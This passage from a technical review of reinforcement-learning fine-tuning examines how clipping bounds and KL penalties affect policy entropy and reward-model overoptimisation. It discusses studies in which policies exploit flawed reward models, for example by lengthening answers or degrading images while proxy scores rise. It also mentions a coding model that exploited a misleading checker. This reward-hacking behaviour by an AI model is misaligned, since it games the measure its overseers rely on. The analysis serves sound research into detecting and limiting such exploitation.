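Park and colleagues also tested a randomly initialised model, because its predictions are nearly uniform and so have no dominant token. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 during training. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a uniform policy has the highest possible entropy, and small changes in probability barely affect entropy near that maximum.

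Their matched experiment on a trained network is more convincing. They updated a 3-billion-parameter model once on a batch, then made four copies of the model and its optimiser state. They updated each copy once more, changing only the clipping. Compared with no clipping, and averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch with real rewards, the upper bound alone lowered entropy by 0.0016, the lower bound alone raised it by 0.0005, and both together lowered it by 0.0009. These are the effects of a single update, and the training recipe made 16 per batch.

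The theory gives the direction of each effect but doesn't prove that the upper bound has the larger effect. One likely reason for the larger effect is that gradients dropped at the upper bound have weights above 1.2, while those dropped at the lower bound have weights below 0.8. Also, a token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper bound but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one, because a range that is symmetric around 1 isn't symmetric in logs.

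### Moving the bounds

The clip range runs from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high, and the two ε values can differ. A larger ε_high allows more updates that raise entropy, and a larger ε_low allows more that lower it.

DAPO raises ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps ε_low at 0.2, a change known as clip-higher. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Cai and colleagues call this difference negligible and point out that the change also removes the upper limit for a token with probability 0.8. But small differences compound over batches. If the bounds held exactly, a token would take 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with DAPO's setting and 22 with the original one.

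In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the updates that clip-higher still removes. They estimated that the updates clipped at the upper bound would together have raised entropy, and those clipped at the lower bound would have lowered it, as Park and colleagues' argument predicts.

The reported accuracy gains from clip-higher vary. With the same 7-billion-parameter model and six mathematics benchmarks, it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 45.5% to 49.8% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but only from 44.2% to 44.7% in Hao and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues scored each method at its best checkpoint on those benchmarks, which may have inflated their figures.

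Hao and colleagues also varied each threshold separately. Entropy fell early in training at every value of ε_high, but at larger values it later recovered and kept growing. Changing ε_low had a more abrupt effect. Entropy rose throughout training at ε_low = 0.1 but fell quickly towards zero at 0.2 or above.

Accuracy was lower when entropy was close to zero or very high. When entropy is close to zero, the responses in a group are nearly identical and tend to receive the same reward, so GRPO has little to compare. When entropy is very high, the policy is so random that few responses are correct.

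Park and colleagues found a similar switch in a grid of 15 settings. Entropy grew out of control at ε_low = 0.1 with all three upper thresholds they tried, but not at 0.15. This sudden change makes ε_low hard to tune.

In the same grid, higher entropy went with higher pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Removing one bound at a time in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

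| Clipping | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower bound | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper bound | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) but was no more accurate on average. The standard deviation of pass@32 between runs was 2.6 to 4.7 points, so the gain is suggestive, and the drop in pass@32 from removing the lower bound could be noise. Removing either bound also made results less consistent, raising the standard deviation of average accuracy on MATH500 from 2 points to at least 11.

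With real rewards, clipping is only one cause of falling entropy. Rewarding correct answers that the model already tends to give also makes the model more certain. In Park and colleagues' experiments, removing the upper clipping bound raised entropy under random rewards but only slowed its fall under real rewards. When Hao and colleagues widened the clipping range so far that almost nothing was clipped, GRPO's entropy still collapsed.

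### Training with one update per batch

In strictly on-policy training, the trainer makes only one update per batch, so clipping is inactive and changing the bounds has no effect. Entropy still collapses in this setting. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with eight updates per batch and with one. In both cases, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

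On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), an alternative to clip-higher, does not use a probability ratio. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, multiplies the updates that raise it by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, and chooses λ for each batch so that the estimated changes cancel. Entropy stayed steady under OPEFO, and average accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch.

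These experiments also show that a policy with very low entropy can still solve a wide range of problems, which complicates the link between entropy and exploration. Single-update GRPO had almost no entropy left, yet it matched clip-higher on average accuracy and beat it on pass@32 for AIME 2024, by 61.3% to 57.7%. The single-update runs used a learning rate 2.8 times higher, so the two methods weren't compared under equal conditions.

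### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved greatly on MATH500 when trained on random rewards, while several other model families did not. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper attributed the gains to the upper clip bound. This bound leaves the probabilities of common tokens more room to rise than those of rare ones, so training would amplify whatever the model already tended to write. If the model's usual reasoning was sound, accuracy could improve even though the rewards contained no information about the answers.

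Others questioned the result itself. Chen and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found evidence that Qwen-Math models had already seen MATH500 material, so random rewards might simply bring out memorised answers. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attributed the result to evaluation artefacts and details of the algorithms, and found that random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

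Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Entropy fell steadily and accuracy on MATH500 sometimes declined with clipping, whereas entropy rose and accuracy often improved without it. They conclude that clipping adds no useful learning signal and that its bias can't account for the gains.

They support this conclusion with a calculation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their estimate the unclipped objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper bound. This argument is weaker than the experiment because it compares absolute sizes. The clipping corrections keep pushing in the same direction, so they accumulate over many batches, while random pushes mostly cancel. In their own runs, the small correction made entropy fall instead of rise.

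The rise without clipping is a second-order effect, so it doesn't appear in Park and colleagues' formula. For a policy with two tokens, Chen and colleagues show that small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below about 0.82 and raise it otherwise. If that token has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20. Adding 1 to its logit lowers the entropy to 0.09, but subtracting 1 raises it to 0.38, so the average rises to 0.24. If both tokens start at 0.5, adding or subtracting 1 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58.

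Lower entropy didn't guarantee better answers. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Park and colleagues found that random rewards with symmetric clipping lowered entropy in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, although the earlier gains appeared mainly in Qwen models.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards damage them less. They measure damage as the advantage that correct responses lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. In a group of 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. These losses equal the total advantage that the correct responses would have had under accurate rewards, so random rewards leave them with no advantage on average. The smaller loss can explain why training is steadier for stronger models, but not why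 their accuracy improves.

The two groups agree that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. Unclipped runs also improved, including the Llama run that later collapsed, which is good evidence that clipping isn't necessary for an improvement. The cause of the improvement is still unsettled.

### How a reference KL penalty affects entropy

A reference KL penalty affects entropy in a different way. The divergence can be written as

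KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − E_π[log π_ref]

Subtracting β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rewards entropy, but it also rewards tokens that are likely under that model. The penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference.

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an entropy of 0.61 nats. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards these probabilities, which raises entropy if the policy gives the first token 0.95 and lowers it if the policy gives that token 0.55. Clipping doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model. Under random rewards, symmetric clipping keeps lowering entropy even when the policy is already more certain than the reference model.

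A plain entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model either. When Xu and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.01, entropy rose out of control after about 400 steps and responses became much longer.

There is little evidence on how strong a reference KL penalty must be to offset the effect of clipping. Park and colleagues repeated their experiments with a very small KL coefficient (β = 0.001), and the two clipping bounds still moved entropy in opposite directions. A larger coefficient might have had more effect. Hao and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) for the view that the penalty preserves entropy, but *ProRL* also used clip-higher, so its results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

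A policy can also drift from the reference while its entropy stays constant. If the policy swaps the two probabilities, giving the first token 0.3 and the second 0.7, its entropy is still 0.61 nats, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.34 nats. Clip bounds tuned to hold entropy constant would allow this change over several batches, whereas the reference KL penalty for it would be 0.34β.

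## Do update limits reduce reward exploitation?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO against imperfect reward models and measured proxy and gold reward as the policies drifted. They remarked that PPO's limit on each update seemed to lead to less exploitation than an explicit penalty on drift, and said they did not know why. Their experiments don't test this, because they never removed or varied PPO's clipping. The experiments do show how exploitation grows with drift, and therefore what a fair test would have to compare.

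### How gold reward changes with drift

Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. The model also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies.

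One of their examples shows how a wider search can find a proxy's mistakes. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.23 and a rambling answer about a tornado 0.90. The gold scores were 0.48 and −0.34. The sponge answer scored highest on the proxy among 10 sampled answers, but the tornado answer scored highest among 100.

In the reinforcement learning runs, gold reward first rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

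gold reward = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √drift

The starting policy scores zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1. Writing u for d divided by its value at the peak gives a curve with no constants left in it:

gold reward / peak gold reward = u · (1 − log u)

Gold reward returns to its starting level at u = 2.72, where the drift is 7.4 times the drift at the peak. Larger proxy models had about the same a and a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

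Noise in the proxy reward can't explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each additional point of proxy reward then adds half a point of gold reward on average, however strongly responses are selected for proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

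### A slower run can look like a safer one

Without a reference KL penalty, drift grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The quadratic approximation predicts this pattern when steps keep pointing in the same direction.

Suppose an update limit halves the speed at which d grows and changes nothing else. The table shows gold reward as a fraction of its peak, calculated from the fitted curve, for a run with this limit and a full-speed run without it. The full-speed run peaks at step 1,000.

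| Steps | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | −0.30 | 0.89 |
| 6,000 | −4.75 | −0.30 |

Comparing the two runs at the same step can't distinguish less exploitation from less training. The slower run passes through the same gold rewards as the faster one, but takes until step 6,000 to get where the faster one was at step 3,000. A trainer who stopped both runs at step 3,000 would wrongly conclude that the limit protects against exploitation. The runs have to be compared at equal drift or equal proxy reward.

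### The reference KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several coefficients for the reference KL penalty. At equal drift, gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty made drift level off sooner, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

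The penalty raised proxy reward at a given drift, as expected, since the ideal policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same drift. It did not raise gold reward at that drift, so the gap between the two rewards was wider with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

Whether this counts as more exploitation depends on whether the comparison is at equal drift or equal proxy reward. Suppose gold reward has passed its peak, and an unpenalised policy reaches a proxy reward of 1.5 at a drift of 100 nats, while a penalised one reaches it at 80. At equal drift, the penalty looks harmful because the penalised policy has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. At equal proxy reward, it looks helpful because the penalised policy has drifted less and so has higher gold reward.

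Gao and colleagues describe PPO's objective as containing an implicit penalty on the step KL, which makes drift grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. They write that this indirect effect appears to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty against the reference model. But they compared PPO alone with PPO plus that penalty, so no run tested training without the implicit one. They plotted the fraction of updates that PPO clipped but did not vary the clip range.

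Comparing policies at equal drift may explain part of the puzzle. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase its drift without affecting the proxy or gold reward. If PPO alone makes more of these changes than PPO with a penalty, it will have a lower proxy reward and a smaller gap between proxy and gold at a given drift, so the policy would look less exploitative even though its answers were no better.

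"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions that its result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and its experiments mostly used PPO's default settings. It also warns against using KL to compare optimisation methods. Picking the best of n samples has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats at n = 60,000, and reinforcement learning used far more divergence for the same change in reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. The same caution about KL should apply to comparing PPO with and without clipping.

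### Clipping compared with a quadratic penalty in RLHF

Çağatan and colleagues tested this more directly by using RLHF to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One version used RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipped objective. The other used CFPO, which replaces clipping with SPO's quadratic penalty on the probability ratio. They trained each version with a reference KL penalty of β = 0.0001 and with none, and took all other settings unchanged from the training library OpenRLHF.

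The main measure of exploitation was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The length-controlled score estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The last column averages six benchmarks of general ability, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and mathematics. All scores are percentages.

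| Update limit | β | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 3.5 | 5.22 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping | 0.0001 | 18.2 | 7.25 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping | 0 | 16.4 | 8.15 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Quadratic penalty | 0.0001 | 17.1 | 11.26 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Quadratic penalty | 0 | 16.1 | 11.55 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The raw win rates under clipping and the quadratic penalty are close, but they differ by 3 to 4 points after controlling for length. During training, responses grew longer as reward rose under clipping, while their length stayed stable under the quadratic penalty. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the clipped models had learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers.

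The clipped models also lost more general ability, which fell by 12% with the reference KL penalty and 16% without it, compared with 4% and 5% under the quadratic penalty. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, the score fell from 58.4% to 43.5% with clipping and to 54.2% with the quadratic penalty (both at β = 0.0001), while knowledge of academic subjects hardly changed under either.

Models trained with the quadratic penalty evidently still won some comparisons because their answers were longer. The starting model's raw score was 1.7 points below its length-controlled score, which suggests that its answers were short. After training with the quadratic penalty, the raw score was 4.5 to 5.8 points above the length-controlled score, a smaller gap than the 8.2 to 10.9 points for clipping. This gap is hard to reconcile with the stable answer lengths during training, though length may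 have changed differently on AlpacaEval's questions than on the training prompts.

The experiment barely tests the reference KL penalty, because β was only 0.0001. At that value, a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points. The runs with and without the penalty are therefore nearly repeats of each other, which is useful because Çağatan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for this experiment. Adding or removing the penalty changed the length-controlled score by at most 0.9 points and IFEval by at most 2.9. Changing the update limit moved them by at least 3.4 and 8.6, so the differences between update limits are probably not noise. Results on individual benchmarks are less reliable. The clipped model scored 81.3% on grade-school mathematics with the penalty and 68.3% without it, and this gap accounts for most of the difference between the two runs' averages.

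The difference in learning speed is a more serious problem for the comparison. Proxy reward rose quickly and then levelled off under clipping, but climbed slowly and steadily under CFPO's quadratic penalty. With ε = 0.2, when a positive-advantage token's ratio reaches 1.1, the slope of the quadratic objective is half that of PPO's, so the penalty slows learning well before the ratio reaches 1.2, where clipping would act. Çağatan and colleagues compare the models at the end of training rather than at equal proxy reward. A clipped run with a lower learning rate, or one stopped earlier, might have had the same scores as CFPO.

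Both versions limited each update, as in the reasoning experiments. If CFPO still has an advantage when the two are compared at equal proxy reward, this would suggest that tighter control of each update reduces exploitation, not that clipping causes it.

### An upper bound that stopped working

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared image-generation runs at nearly equal proxy reward. The models turn random noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps. Existing methods for training them with GRPO (Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO) add fresh noise at each step, so each step counts as a random action with its own probability ratio.

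The added noise follows a normal distribution. If an update has moved the centre of that distribution by m standard deviations, a sampled step has

log w = −m²/2 − m · z

where z is a standard normal variable. The first term is never positive, so the average log-ratio is below zero. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps positive-advantage samples from reaching the upper clip bound. In their Flow-GRPO runs, the share of ratios above the bound stayed at zero, while many fell below the lower bound at the last denoising step. Clipping still stopped some updates that made low-scoring images less likely, but never one that made high-scoring images more likely. Proxy scores kept rising as picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt collapsed.

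The shift also occurs in language models, although Wang and colleagues present it as peculiar to image models. For any policy, the average of log w over samples from the old policy equals minus the step KL. In one dimension, the shift can't explain an inactive upper bound, because almost half of all ratios are above 1 when m is small.

The negative shift in the log-ratio could explain an imbalance between ratios above and below 1 if the log-ratio is averaged over an image's many dimensions, because averaging shrinks the random term but not the shift. With m = 0.05 in each of 10,000 dimensions, the average log-ratio would be −0.00125 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, so fewer than 1% of ratios would exceed 1. GSPO averages log-ratios over the tokens of a response, so long responses could in principle produce a similar imbalance.

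GRPO-Guard centres the log-ratio on zero by adding back m²/2, then rescales it so that one clip range suits every denoising step. It also reweights the steps, which reduced the difference in their gradient sizes from about twentyfold to 2.5-fold. With these changes, clipping occurred about equally often at the upper and lower bounds.

The training rewards were GenEval (which checks the number, colour and position of objects), a test of legible text in the image, and PickScore (a model of human preference). The gold score averages the scores of three other image-quality models, scaled so that the starting model scores 1. None of the runs used a reference KL penalty.

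| Base method and training reward | Proxy score, original → repaired | Gold score, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| Flow-GRPO, text | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| DanceGRPO, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| DanceGRPO, text | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

After the repair, gold scores are higher in all five cases at almost the same proxy score and after the same number of training steps, so slower learning can't explain the difference. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks also preferred the repaired models' images. These results are better evidence than CFPO's that the form of an update limit can affect how much real quality a policy loses in reaching a given proxy reward.

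It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from clipping, because the repaired runs also used a learning rate one third to two thirds as high, a different clip range and the new weights on the denoising steps. In an ablation on the text task, centring the ratio alone substantially reduced the fall in gold score, and equalising the ratio's spread across steps reduced it further. A different reweighting of the steps, which kept the faulty ratio, sped up learning but made the collapse happen earlier. These results suggest that the faulty ratio contributed to the collapse. But centring the ratio also changes the gradients of samples inside the clip range, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of a working upper bound.

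The repair also left some exploitation. With Flow-GRPO and the GenEval reward, the repaired model's final gold score was still 11% below the starting model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't eliminate exploitation caused by flaws in the reward model. Their gold score also doesn't reflect all of the damage. In the PickScore runs, it rose by 16% under ordinary Flow-GRPO, even though the model drew nearly the same face for every random seed and gave people distorted bodies.

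### Changing the reward instead of the restraint

If exploitation comes from errors in the reward model, correcting those errors should reduce the need to limit policy change. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. They trained it using PPO with two reward models, both with and without a reference KL penalty.

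The first was an ordinary reward model. The second started as a copy of it and went through a further stage of training, which repeats three steps:

1. The trainer samples up to 64 summaries of each post from a fixed policy and picks the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. It changes the reward model to lower that summary's score relative to a summary from the reference model.
3. At the same time, it keeps the reward model accurate on the human preference data.

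Summaries that score well only because of an error lose their high scores, since nothing in the preference data supports those scores. Xu and colleagues call the result pessimistic because it gives low scores where the evidence for high ones is weak.

A judge model then compared each trained policy's summaries with human ones. The model before reinforcement learning won 25.6% of these comparisons.

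| Reward model | Reference KL penalty | Win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty left the policy much worse than when it started. PPO was still limiting each update, but this did not keep the policy near its starting point. Xu and colleagues don't report PPO's clip range and did not vary it, so a tighter one might have delayed the decline.

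This benefit from the reference KL penalty is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. The penalised policy stopped at 9 nats, while the unpenalised one went on to 193. Xu and colleagues compare only the final policies, so they don't show that the penalty did more than stop the drift early. To show that, they would have had to test the unpenalised policy as it passed 9 nats.

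The KL penalty is usually expected to help because it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model saw in training, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They identify constraints on the policy as the key to making PPO work for RLHF. They also found that response length and divergence from the starting model were more informative about stability than the reward, and they recommend watching both during training.

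With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty lowered the win rate by nearly 5 points. The unpenalised policy drifted 114 nats and still wrote good summaries, so a large drift alone isn't evidence of exploitation. Whether drift does harm depends on how reliable the reward model is on the outputs the policy drifts towards.

In comparisons with human summaries, the pessimistic reward did little better than the best ordinary set-up. Averaged over two random seeds, the unpenalised policy with the pessimistic reward won 41.4% of these comparisons, and the penalised policy with the ordinary reward won 40.5%. However, when the two policies were compared directly, the one with the pessimistic reward won 57.2% of the time. The experiments cover small models and short tasks, and a policy trained for longer might find errors that 64 samples did not reveal.

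Another way to correct the reward model is to collect new judgements during the run and train a new one. Gao and colleagues worked out what their fitted curve implies if the trainer does this k times. If each stage follows the same curve and the distances d add up, the peak in gold reward is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. They expect this to fail when k is large, and they did not test it. An update limit on its own changes how many steps the policy takes to reach the peak of the fitted curve, but does not move the peak.

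### What is exploited, and how soon

With exact updates and a step KL penalty, a tighter limit only makes the policy pass through the same stages more slowly. At any given level of proxy reward, the mixture of real improvement and exploitation is the same.

Clipping can change the mix of exploits a policy learns, because it slows some changes more than others. Suppose a reward model overrates two habits: padding, which appears in 20% of responses, and an odd phrase, which appears in 0.1%. If clipping treated each habit as a single action and capped the relative increase in its probability at 20% per iteration, padding could reach half of all responses in 6 iterations, while the odd phrase would need 35. A run that stopped after 10 iterations could pad most responses and almost never use the phrase, but a longer run could exploit both.

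Clipping would also delay a rare habit that deserved its high score, like the self-correcting words in MiniMax's experiments, because it works the same way whether or not the proxy reward matches the gold reward. It therefore favours real improvement over exploitation only if exploitation starts out rarer in the particular model, which it may not.

The experiments fit this account. CFPO's results are consistent with a change in timing alone. GRPO-Guard's results are harder to explain by timing alone and suggest that a badly unbalanced limit can make a policy lose more quality at the same proxy reward. But no limit in these experiments made a flawed reward safe to optimise indefinitely. Xu and colleagues' policy collapsed under PPO, as did the coding model Rad and colleagues trained with clipping and a slightly misleading checker.

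Update limits mainly delay reward exploitation. They can also change which flaws a policy exploits first, though the evidence for this comes mostly from image models. The delay helps a trainer who measures gold reward during the run, because it leaves more checkpoints to choose from before gold reward declines. Without those measurements, the trainer can't tell from a rising proxy reward when to stop. A reference KL penalty can stop the policy's drift without them, but only if β is large enough, and choosing β well also requires some measure of gold reward.

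A direct test of Gao and colleagues' remark would vary the clip range, including a setting with no clipping, while keeping the reward model and learning rate fixed. It would compare gold reward at equal proxy reward and at equal drift, over several random seeds. If the gold reward curves coincided across clip ranges, clipping would be affecting only how fast the policy changes, but if they differed, it would be changing what the policy learns to exploit.
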